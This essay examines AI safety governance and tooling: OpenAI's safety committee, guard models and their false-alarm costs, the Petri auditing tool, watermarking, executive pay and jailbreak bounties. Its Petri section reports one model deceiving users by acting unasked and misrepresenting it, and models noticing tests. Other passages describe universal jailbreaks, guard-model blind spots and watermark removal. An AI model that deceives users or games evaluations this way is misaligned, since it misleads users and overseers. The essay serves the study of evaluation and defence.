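Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI showed that a board's formal power over a company can be hard to use. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. The staff and Microsoft could severely damage OpenAI if the board held to its decision, and Altman returned within five days. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

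OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. Altman left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The restructuring of October 2025 gave the committee a firmer legal position. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The original non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' profits, so they had more to gain from rapid growth.

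The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety conditions in return for not opposing the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within the framework's thresholds. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Nearly all the other directors served on both when the restructuring took effect, so the Foundation's board was overseeing a company board with mostly the same members.

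There is no public evidence that the committee has ever stopped a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays until OpenAI had put certain protections in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Neither of OpenAI's August 2026 announcements mentions the committee. Management seems to have decided on those pauses itself, after an incident that gave it strong reasons to be careful.

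The committee may have influenced these decisions in private, and management might delay a doubtful release to avoid a veto. But the committee's power will matter most when management wants to release a model and the committee does not. OpenAI has not disclosed any such disagreement, and employees and investors have not had to choose sides in public as they did in 2023.

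## Safety tools that developers release for others to use

Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework govern those companies' own models. Many people use AI through other businesses, which build products such as chatbots or games on models that someone else trained and may have no safety team. AI developers have released free tools for these businesses and for researchers. Some tools filter a model's inputs and outputs, some test how a model behaves, and some mark its output so that people can later tell where it came from.

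### Guard models with a fixed list and with a written policy

Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model built on its Llama 2 language model, in December 2023. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama Guard* how it checks a conversation:

1. The chatbot's software tells Llama Guard whether to check the user's message or the chatbot's reply.
2. It adds a numbered list of harms, with a short description of what each one covers.
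3. It adds the conversation.
4. Llama Guard answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, gives the numbers of the harms it found.

After Llama Guard classifies a message, a company's software can block the message, log it or send it to a person. The software can also use the probability that Llama Guard gives to the word "unsafe", so the company can choose how high that probability must be before the software acts.

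Meta's red team labelled 13,997 examples to train the first version of Llama Guard. In some, Meta removed a harm from the list of harms and changed the correct answer to "safe", which taught the model to consider only the harms listed. A company could therefore swap in its own list. In practice, people mostly treat the list as fixed, and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of safety tests, classifies every version of Llama Guard as unable to take user-defined categories. Llama Guard 4 (2025) handles images as well as text. Meta trained it on 14 categories, 13 of them based on a list by the industry consortium MLCommons.

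In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model in two sizes that checks content against a company's own policy. The company writes the policy in ordinary language and sends it with the content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the verdict is wrong, the company can read the model's reasoning and reword the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which no standard list of harms would include.

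This flexibility makes gpt-oss-safeguard slower. At its highest reasoning setting, the smaller version wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item in one test, whereas Llama Guard writes only a few. In areas such as biology, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses its internal reasoning model only on the content they flag. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

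### How well they work

Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, in the company's own test, the model caught 69 per cent of harmful replies in English and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of harmless ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43 per cent of harmful replies. Meta warns that the model may lack the up-to-date knowledge to judge defamation or false claims about elections, and that attackers may be able to trick it.

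OpenAI gave its models a harder task, in which they had to apply several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on all of them. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version scored 46.3 per cent, the smaller one 43.6 per cent, and OpenAI's unreleased internal model 52.2 per cent.

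Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells guard models, ran Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard on the same requests in *BELLS-O*, so their results can be compared directly. Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of harmless ones. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89.0 per cent and wrongly flagged none. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5 per cent with almost no false alarms when asked whether each request was harmful, so a company with an ordinary content policy may not need a specialised model.

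Waibl and colleagues used only clear-cut requests, and borderline ones are harder to classify. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) included many borderline cases and allowed each model to flag at most 5 per cent of the safe items. Under that limit, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 66.1 per cent of harmful requests but only 35.4 per cent of harmful replies. It tends to give its verdicts very high confidence scores, whether they are right or wrong, so a company that requires a higher score loses many correct flags along with the false ones. Ovalle and colleagues work for Reflection, which makes a competing guard model, and they used Reflection's policy. Reflection's model came first, as expected, but the gap between clear and borderline cases is believable.

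Disguised requests also cause problems. Waibl and colleagues tested dedicated jailbreak detectors, and all wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the harmless requests worded like a jailbreak. Hardly any system could reliably read a harmful request drawn as a picture made of text characters.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a company's chatbot gets a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard model that catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. About 8.7 per cent of its 10,940 flags would be correct.

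If staff spend a minute on each flag, the review takes about 182 hours and costs nearly $5,500 at $30 an hour. Running the guard model costs far less. At the prices Waibl and colleagues paid, it costs roughly $50 per million requests with Llama Guard 4 and $80 with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. The company could save the staff time by blocking every flagged request automatically, but then it would refuse 9,990 harmless requests, and some of the customers who sent them may leave. Whether the company reviews the flagged requests or blocks them all, 50 harmful requests get through.

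The table applies the published error rates to the same million requests.

| Guard model and test | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, independent test | 704 | 19,980 | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's test on replies | 690 | 109,890 | 0.6% |
| Smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, independent test | 890 | 0 to about 13,000 | 6% to 100% |
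| Smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, competitor's test | 661 | Up to 49,950 | 1.3% or more |

The range for gpt-oss-safeguard in the independent test is wide because Waibl and colleagues used only 300 harmless requests. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 requests could still have a true error rate of up to 1.3 per cent. That is precise enough for ranking guard models but not for working out how many reviewers to hire. The competitor's test probably understates performance on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline requests.

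Catching more of the harmful requests would barely help, because nearly all the flagged requests are harmless. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar calculation for a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks. If attacks make up 0.1 per cent of traffic and the defence wrongly stops only one in a thousand harmless interactions, fewer than half of the interactions it stops are attacks.

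A second check helps much more. If the company runs another model with the same error rates on the 10,940 flagged requests, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nine flags in ten are correct. However, nearly 50 more harmful requests get through. This calculation optimistically assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but both may well flag the same harmless question about poisons.

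### Petri, in which models audit a model

Guard models work while a product is running. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is for finding out how a model behaves before people rely on it. Anthropic built it because models can now do far more than researchers can test by hand. An audit goes as follows:

1. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. For example, the model comes across private information that could clear someone of an accusation.
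2. An auditor model acts out the situation over many turns, writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the tested model uses.
3. A separate check looks at each of the auditor's moves and asks for a rewrite if it seems unrealistic.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, flattery and power-seeking.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models and found problems including deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. The tests in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) were more thorough. Two auditors each put a model through 181 situations, and three judges each scored all 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it.

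Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges. Anthropic reduced the risk of favouritism by using judges from three companies, but it still chose the situations and traits, and a company is likely to think of the failures it has already worked on. The scores are also only relative. A model's deception score depends on how many of the situations encourage deception, so a low score doesn't mean the model rarely deceives people in ordinary use.

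The more serious problem is that models notice they are being tested. Anthropic rewrote the situations and added the realism check. Together, these changes reduced signs of this awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. But they also made the opportunities to misbehave harder to spot, and some models missed them, so good behaviour in the test may only mean that a model did not see the opportunity.

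In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of Petri, its AI testing tool, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that evaluates AI (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets researchers adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. The change of owner may matter more than the new features, because other developers have good reason to distrust a test that a competitor controls.

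### SynthID and C2PA

Companies that signed the 2023 White House pledges promised to develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark into the content itself. C2PA, an open standard written by a coalition of the same name, attaches a record of where a file came from.

At each step, a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words. The text version of SynthID slightly raises the probabilities of some of these words according to a secret pattern. A detector with access to the pattern checks whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance.

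A simplified example shows why SynthID's watermark is easier to detect in longer text. Suppose a text contains 200 places where two words would do equally well, and SynthID makes the model pick the favoured word 70 per cent of the time. The watermarked text would have about 140 favoured words. Ordinary text would have about 100, and its chance of having 140 or more is less than one in ten million. With ten such places, the watermarked text would have about seven favoured words, and ordinary text would have at least that many about one time in six.

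Google DeepMind (2024) found that SynthID's text watermark works best on long and varied answers. The watermark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but a thorough rewrite can greatly weaken it. EBU Spotlight reports that internet users have also made tools that they say remove SynthID from images.

With C2PA, a camera or image generator adds a readable record to the file of what made it, and signs the record cryptographically so that others can detect tampering. Editing software can add its own entries. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it's easily lost, for instance in a screenshot. The two methods therefore complement each other, and OpenAI uses both for its images. It began adding C2PA records in 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks and previewed a public tool for checking whether an image came from OpenAI.

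Google maintains SynthID, and C2PA's members maintain the C2PA standard, which had reached at least version 2.1 by 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that neither covers images from tools that don't use them. A missing mark is therefore almost no evidence that a person made an image, although a mark is good evidence that an AI system did. Marking is of limited use against fraud because a careful fraudster will choose a generator that doesn't mark its images.

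### Why developers give tools away

Developers have already paid much of the cost of these tools by the time they release them. OpenAI built its internal reasoning model for its own products, and Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Publishing a version of such a tool adds little expense and brings in outside help. OpenAI asked for feedback on gpt-oss-safeguard, the version it released, and Anthropic invites researchers to contribute new situations for Petri. OpenAI also gave up little of its lead, because gpt-oss-safeguard scored below the internal model.

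Giving a tool away also improves a company's reputation and can make its methods the standard. If other developers test their models with Petri, they start from Anthropic's idea of bad behaviour. Massin (2026), who runs Google's relations with EU institutions, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners on SynthID. Each new partner makes Google's detector more useful.

A free guard model can also promote the developer's other models, because a business is more likely to build on Llama if a matching filter comes with it. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a product containing Llama Guard 4 to display "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need Meta's permission to use the filter.

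Meta's recent conduct fits this commercial motive. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) describes as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, although Meta said it hoped to release future versions openly. With less reason to promote Llama, Meta has less reason to keep Llama Guard up to date. In August 2026, the newest version in *TRACE* was still the one from 2025, though Meta may have had other reasons for the gap. Businesses can keep using Llama Guard 4 even if Meta stops updating it, but a filter becomes less effective as attackers learn to get around it.

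### Why other companies use them

For an adopter, a free safety tool has much the same effect as a reward for being careful. In the two-company example, keeping the safety checks would become the better choice if a tool cut their cost by more than 2. But software is often the smaller part of the cost. A company that downloads a free guard model still has to pay people to deal with the model's mistakes.

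Ease of installation also matters. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so a small firm can run it on its own machine. Llama Guard 4 also fits on one card, but it can be awkward to install. The AI company Mozilla.ai offers a package that lets developers use various guard models through the same interface. According to its guide to *Llama Guard*, the package supports version 3 but deliberately leaves out version 4 because of the software that version 4 needs for images. Some developers will probably stay with version 3 for that reason alone.

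Customers and regulators can also create demand. A bank buying a chatbot may ask what stops it from giving advice on committing crimes, and a supplier with a well-known guard model can point to it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists dangers such as help with weapons and large cyberattacks, and Waibl and colleagues based their categories on these dangers so that companies could use the results to show what their filters cover. Unless buyers ask for error rates, this demand gives companies more reason to have a filter than to make sure it works well.

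### ROOST and shared upkeep

Free software goes out of date unless someone maintains it, but its users have an incentive to let others pay for that work. ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that tries to share the cost. Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched it in February 2025 with more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). Its first aim was to help online services find and report child sexual abuse material.

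ROOST builds on tools that companies donate, and handles the licensing, packaging and maintenance that a donor might neglect once its own needs change. Discord gave it Osprey, software that applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens. A Discord director told Columbia's Institute of Global Politics that good safety tools "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". ROOST's other main tool, Coop, lets human reviewers work through flagged content. ROOST released version 1.0 of Coop in June 2026.

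These tools help with the work that remains after a guard model is in place. A small platform could use gpt-oss-safeguard to flag posts, Osprey to decide which flags need attention, and Coop to send those to a person for review. ROOST also helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which explains to companies how to word a policy.

The arrangement works partly because the founders are large enough to gain even if others use the tools for free. Discord still runs Osprey, so improvements by ROOST or other users help Discord too. Online abusers also move between platforms, so each platform has some interest in the others' defences. But ROOST depends on a few big donors, and it is too new to know whether they'll keep funding it after the launch publicity fades.

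### How many people use the tools

Llama Guard 4 had 76,428 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, according to a May 2026 copy of its page. That number could overstate its use, because an automated system may download the model again every time it restarts, and a student may download it once and never run it. It could also understate its use, because a company can download the model once and check millions of conversations, and the count excludes those who use it through a cloud service. The count also doesn't measure whether companies act on the model's flags.

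Named adopters are better evidence of use, although most of the names come from the tools' promoters. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri in its research. OpenAI named Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro as early testers of gpt-oss-safeguard, but a company that tests a tool may decide not to use it.

SynthID has the largest usage figure. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* reports that Google had marked more than 20 billion items with it. Google can reach such a figure by marking what its own products make, so the figure reflects the scale of Google's output more than the tool's appeal to others. OpenAI's decision to use SynthID on its own images is better evidence of that appeal, because OpenAI competes directly with Google.

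There seems to be no published survey of how many businesses that build on AI models run a guard model. Such a survey would be more useful than any of these counts, particularly if it also covered what the businesses do when the guard model flags something.

### Whether free tools shift the responsibility

Critics can object that a free tool lets a developer pass its responsibility on. The developer can release a powerful model with a filter, then blame any harm on businesses that failed to install the filter or set it up properly. Meta's licence for Llama 4, which also covers Llama Guard 4, supports this reading because it provides the software "as is" and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it suits their purpose. Such terms are common for free software, but they leave the risk with users, and small companies are the least able to judge it. A firm with five employees can't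 easily test a guard model in several languages, let alone review 10,940 flags.

A business that uses a safety tool knows things the tool's developer doesn't. A question about drug doses is normal on a site for nurses and worrying on one for teenagers, and only the business knows which site it runs. OpenAI also hasn't handed its own safety duties to these businesses. It presents gpt-oss-safeguard as one layer among several, trains its own models to refuse harmful requests, and in some recent launches spent up to 16 per cent of its total computing power on safety reasoning.

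The reply is convincing for harms that depend on the setting, but much less so for help with biological weapons, which is dangerous on any website. The developer is also much better able to test for that danger than a small business is. If the developer has released the model's weights, a separate filter protects only against the customers of businesses that choose to use it. Anyone who wants the model for an attack can download it and run it without the filter.

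## Microsoft's link between pay and security, and what AI companies reward

A safety framework is weaker if the people who apply it lose money by doing so. Executives and staff at AI companies usually hold shares, which tend to gain value when the company grows quickly. In 2024 Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to cybersecurity. The scheme covers all of Microsoft's systems and products and was not designed for AI. But it is an example of a large AI company using pay to support a goal that competes with growth.

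### Two breaches and a critical report

In 2023 a Chinese hacking group called Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge email credentials, and read the messages of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. Later that year a Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, guessed the password of an old test account and got into the mailboxes of Microsoft's leaders. TechRadar's *Microsoft is tying executive pay to security performance* cites these two attacks as the background to the pay scheme.

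The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the Chinese attack and reported in April 2024. It called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). The Stack's *Microsoft unleashes new deputy CISOs promises 100 changes* quotes the board's finding that Microsoft had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". The criticism was embarrassing and also threatened Microsoft's business, because the US government is one of its largest customers.

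Microsoft responded on 3 May with *Security above all else* (2024), in which it promised to base part of its senior leadership team's pay on progress towards its security plans and milestones. The plans were part of the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide programme it had started the previous November. In a separate summary of its answers to the review board, Microsoft (2024) listed the pay link alongside technical promises, such as keeping all security logs for at least two years. Executives would review progress every week, and the company's board would review it every quarter.

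Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review. In a memo that summer, which the press published, it told staff to put security first in any trade-off and warned that neglecting it could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. Unlike the executive pay scheme, this rule covers the engineers who write the code. But Microsoft hasn't published how often a poor security record has cost an employee money.

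### How much money is at stake

The first financial consequence came outside the new scheme. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the fiscal year ending in June 2024 because of the security failures. *Satya Nadella’s wage reaches US$96 million as Microsoft shares rise* puts the reduced bonus at $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent that year, to $79.1 million, because his share awards grew so much.

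Security became a separate category in the following year's bonus. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), a report to shareholders that covers executive pay, gives enough detail to calculate what each goal was worth to Nadella. The table shows each goal's value if he exactly met every target.

| Part of Nadella's pay, fiscal 2025 | Value at target | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
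| Cash bonus, financial | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Cash bonus, product and customers | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Cash bonus, culture | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Cash bonus, security | $0.75 million | The board's judgement |
| Shares, cloud | $35 million | Growth in cloud revenue |
| Shares, consumer services | $7.5 million | Growth in consumer revenue |
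| Shares, Xbox | $7.5 million | Growth in Xbox revenue |

Security therefore accounted for 10 per cent of the cash bonus but only 1.25 per cent of the whole package. Growth in Xbox revenue was worth ten times as much. The final number of shares also depended on how Microsoft's shareholder returns compared with those of other large companies.

The board could score each of the three judged categories from 0 to 200 per cent. It gave Nadella 140 per cent for security, which accounted for $1.05 million of his $9.555 million bonus. If it had given him zero for security, he would still have received about $8.5 million. The scheme was never as strict as TechRadar's headline suggested, which was that nobody would get a bonus if Microsoft was hacked.

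For fiscal 2026, Nadella's total pay fell by about 6 per cent, from $96.4 million to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, cites a report that a 5 per cent fall in Xbox content revenue, rather than anything related to security, had reduced his cash bonus. A year earlier, Xbox had its own target only in the share awards, not the cash bonus, so Microsoft may have changed the bonus formula.

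### Whether security improved

Microsoft's proxy statement credits Nadella with assigning the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the programme. It also reports measurable progress in all six of the programme's areas, including protecting identity systems and detecting threats. Work on that scale very likely improved security at least somewhat.

However, the number of engineers measures effort rather than results. The board's other reasons for the score of 140 per cent included a new security programme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Both may be worthwhile, but neither shows that Microsoft is harder to break into than it was in 2023. The company published exact targets for revenue and operating income but no numerical target for the security category.

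In July 2025, soon after the scored year, attackers, including Chinese state groups, broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A patch Microsoft had issued earlier that month hadn't fully fixed the flaws. One incident can't prove that the programme failed, since almost every government and large company uses Microsoft's products and attackers will always try to get in. Outsiders can't tell whether the programme worked. The review board might have returned to check, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

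Another weakness is that executives can be paid before a security failure comes to light. The key that Storm-0558 used dated from 2016, so any executive who had earned a bonus for good security that year would have received it long before anyone discovered the theft. Microsoft can reclaim executives' pay after misconduct or a correction to its accounts, but a breach discovered years later wouldn't by itself meet either condition.

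### Whether the scheme covers AI safety

AI safety is not one of the listed measures. The security category covers finding and reducing cybersecurity risks, responding to attacks, customer trust, and a culture in which staff think about security. Protecting model weights from theft would plausibly count, but withholding a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not fit any of these measures.

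In the culture category, the board credited Nadella with leadership on AI policy, including the promotion of "responsible AI innovation and diffusion". The phrase combines caution with wider use, and the board did not weight it separately. In the product category, it praised him for making every data-centre region "AI-first" and for Copilot apps that passed 100 million monthly users. An executive could tell from these reasons that the board rewards the spread of AI and expects it to be responsible, but not what happens when the two conflict.

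No frontier AI developer is known to have disclosed a bonus that depends on how safe its models are. Some may have one without disclosing it, since private companies seldom have to explain their executives' pay. Anthropic's first annual proxy statement as a listed company should show whether its safety policy affects what its leaders earn.

### Why rewarding one task can harm another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why a bonus for one part of a job can lead people to neglect the rest. People have limited time and attention, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others, especially those the employer can't easily measure.

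Suppose an engineer has ten hours to divide between shipping new features and safety work. For each task, the company pays a bonus equal to a weight times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour on a task earns less than the one before. The engineer earns the most by dividing the time so that the last few minutes on each task earn the same amount.

If both tasks have a weight of 1, the engineer spends five hours on each. Now suppose the company wants its product out sooner and raises the weight on shipping to 3. Nine hours of shipping and one of safety earn 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, the most that any split can earn, while an even split would earn about 8.9. Safety work therefore falls from five hours to one, a drop of 80 per cent, even though the company has not cut its reward for safety. In this model, the hours divide in proportion to the squares of the weights, so tripling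 the weight on shipping gives it nine times as many hours as safety.

Under the same formula, Nadella's cash bonus, with a weight of 10 on security and 90 on everything else, would lead him to spend about seven minutes of the ten hours on security. That figure isn't a literal prediction, because good security also protects Microsoft's revenue and a chief executive can assign thousands of other people to the work. But it suggests that the money alone can't explain much of what Nadella did about security. The scheme may have mattered mainly because it showed managers that the board was watching.

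Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary is sometimes best. An engineer who doesn't mind shipping features or doing safety work, and who earns the same either way, has no reason to neglect the safety work a manager asks for. A company can also assign features and safety to different people, so that a large bonus for shipping doesn't take any hours away from safety work.

### How a bad safety target misleads

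Raising the weight on safety in bonuses to match the weight on shipping works as a remedy if the bonuses measure safety itself. In practice, companies measure a proxy, such as the number of security problems an engineer closes.

Suppose that in five hours the engineer can either close 20 trivial problems, each of which would have cost the company $100, or repair one serious flaw that would have cost it $100,000. The serious repair prevents 50 times as much damage as the 20 trivial fixes combined but counts as only one fix, so an engineer who wants the bonus will choose the trivial problems. If the company then triples the weight on safety, the engineer will spend nine hours on trivial problems and one on shipping features. The company's safety statistics will look excellent, but it will lose useful features and gain almost no protection.

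AI safety has many targets of this kind. For example, an executive with a bonus tied to xAI's limit on dishonesty would have a strong reason to make sure a model passed the honesty test, whether or not it became more honest in ordinary use. A bonus for having few incidents could be worse, because someone who lost pay for each alarm from OpenAI's monitoring would have a reason to argue for less sensitive monitoring.

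Microsoft avoids the counting problem by letting its board judge security as a whole, but a board that likes its executives can easily be generous. The marks in the proxy statement were too high and too similar to put much pressure on anyone. Security was the lowest of Nadella's three judged categories, and his mark was still 40 per cent above target. Three of the four other executives received the same overall mark for the judged part of their bonuses, 156.67 per cent, although one runs finance, one sales and one legal and policy work.

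A company could reduce both problems by using a few measures that are hard to fake, along with the judgement of people outside management. It could hire testers to attack its systems without warning and base executives' pay on how far the testers got. It could also hold back part of each bonus for several years and cancel it if a serious flaw from that period emerged. These arrangements cost money and annoy executives, which may be why they are uncommon.

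### What companies reward when they reward AI

Most companies don't tie executive pay to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, an article by Haggerty on Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum, reports a review of about 2,500 proxy statements that US public companies filed in 2026. Only 58 companies, or about 2 per cent, included AI in their executives' incentives. Haggerty's employer, Pearl Meyer, a consultancy that advises boards on pay, carried out the review.

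About 7 of the 58 companies had an explicit AI measure. About 35 included AI in a broader goal, such as modernising the company's technology, and the other 16 or so considered it when they judged an executive's individual performance. Most rewarded executives for adopting AI, reorganising work around it, or building skills. Only a few tied pay directly to revenue or profit from AI.

Haggerty doesn't count how many companies rewarded safety or governance. Of the seven companies that the article describes without naming, three include governance:

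- a life sciences company, whose goals cover training, governance and adoption;
- a financial services company, whose goals cover governance, adoption and deployment;
- a company that expects one executive to set guidelines for using AI and to manage the risks, as well as to promote its use.

In each case, governance appears alongside wider use of AI, and the article doesn't mention a company that would pay an executive for deciding against a deployment. Seven examples are too few to show how common this is, and most of these companies probably use AI rather than develop it. But the pattern matches the two-task problem, since a company can easily count how many employees use a tool but would struggle to measure the harm that a careful rollout prevented.

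One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance component of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption worth roughly 5 per cent. Haggerty warns that such measures may reward a company for installing tools that hardly anyone uses. An adoption target can therefore be a poor guide even to the commercial value of AI, and it gives executives no reason to ask whether a particular use is safe.

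### Cash or shares for the people who assess risk

Shares matter more than bonuses at the leading AI developers because they make up so much of employees' pay, including that of the people who test new models and advise on whether to release them. An evaluator who holds $2 million in shares and expects a long delay to reduce their price by 10 per cent stands to lose $200,000 by recommending the delay. Even an honest person in that position may find reasons to doubt a worrying test result.

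A simple remedy would be to pay risk evaluators entirely in cash, so that they earn the same whether or not the company releases a model. Anthropic already applies this principle to its trustees and to the outside reviewers of its risk reports. It is odd to hold the people who read a report to a stricter standard than the people who produce the evidence in it.

A developer that spends billions on computing power can afford to pay the staff who evaluate risk in cash instead of shares, so the common objection about cost is weak. Suppose an experienced researcher earns $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in shares. Replacing the shares of 1,000 such employees with cash would cost $600 million a year. Only a small part of the staff evaluates risk, though, and for 50 people the cost would be $30 million. The company would also keep the shares it no longer gave them.

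Another objection is that evaluators should have something to lose. If they hold as many shares as everyone else and still recommend stopping, their colleagues know they mean it, because the recommendation costs them money. Evaluators on a separate pay scheme might also seem like outsiders, and colleagues may be more willing to accept a decision that hurts the company from people they see as part of the same team.

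Supporters of paying evaluators in cash reply that a company should act on the evidence of danger, regardless of how much the person giving the warning lost by it. If staff will believe a warning only from someone who lost money by giving it, the company's risk management is already broken. That is right in principle, but real companies may well have this problem. Cash would remove one reason for evaluators to stay silent or soften their findings. But if evaluators already speak up and executives ignore them, changing the evaluators' pay would do little, because the executives still hold shares.

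The staff revolt after Sam Altman's dismissal shows how much power employees with shares can have over a decision. Paying a few evaluators in cash would not have changed what everyone else at OpenAI stood to lose.

A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Testers clearly do, but in a sense the executives who make the final decision do too, and they are the least likely to give up their shares. Researchers who move between safety work and model development would have to switch pay schemes each time, which might discourage them from taking safety jobs. An evaluator paid a large cash salary could still be dismissed and lose it, so Caputo's proposal to protect OpenAI's safety group from removal would complement the change.

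Another proposal is to pay evaluators nothing until their warnings are proved correct, then give them a very large prize. This would exclude anyone who can't live for years without a salary, and evaluators who ran short of money would be easier to influence. Companies could also give all staff shares that pay out only if advanced AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world. This would give everyone a stake in that outcome, but someone would have to judge whether it had happened, perhaps decades later and with fortunes depending on the decision.

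On balance, cash seems better than shares for the people who run the tests and write the recommendations. The signal that shares provide is useful only when an evaluator warns of a danger, but shares tempt evaluators to stay quiet in every test. How strongly is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay, so evaluators who expect a pause to make them poorer may sometimes be wrong.

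Shares can also influence people after they leave a company. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, put former employees at risk of losing their shares if they criticised the company.

### Bounties for outsiders

A bug bounty avoids the two-task problem because the outsiders who take part have no product to ship. Anthropic and OpenAI have extended their bounties from ordinary security holes to jailbreaks. Their largest safety prizes are for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

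In August 2024 Anthropic announced an invitation-only programme that offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It used the programme to test an early version of the classifiers that later became part of its ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic reported that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and none of them got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. However, the early version also refused far too many harmless requests, which made it easier to defend but would have made it very hard to sell.

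Anthropic then improved the classifiers and opened a public contest in February 2025. The contest had eight levels, with $10,000 for the first person to pass them all and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Over about a week, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 in total, or about $15 per participant hour. Hiring security specialists for that long would have cost far more. In May 2025, Anthropic raised the top reward in its invitation-only programme to $25,000.

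OpenAI launched its general bug bounty in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000 for security holes, excluding jailbreaks. It raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. That year, it also set up separate jailbreak contests to test the biological safeguards of particular models, including GPT-5. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its test questions with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so using several jailbreaks. Participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings.

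Keeping a working jailbreak secret is reasonable, because publishing it would help the people the safeguard is meant to stop. But OpenAI's agreement also covers findings that would embarrass the company without helping an attacker. The public has to rely on OpenAI to disclose how many people tried, how long they spent and whether they succeeded. Anthropic's contest was more informative because the company published those details even though participants had won.

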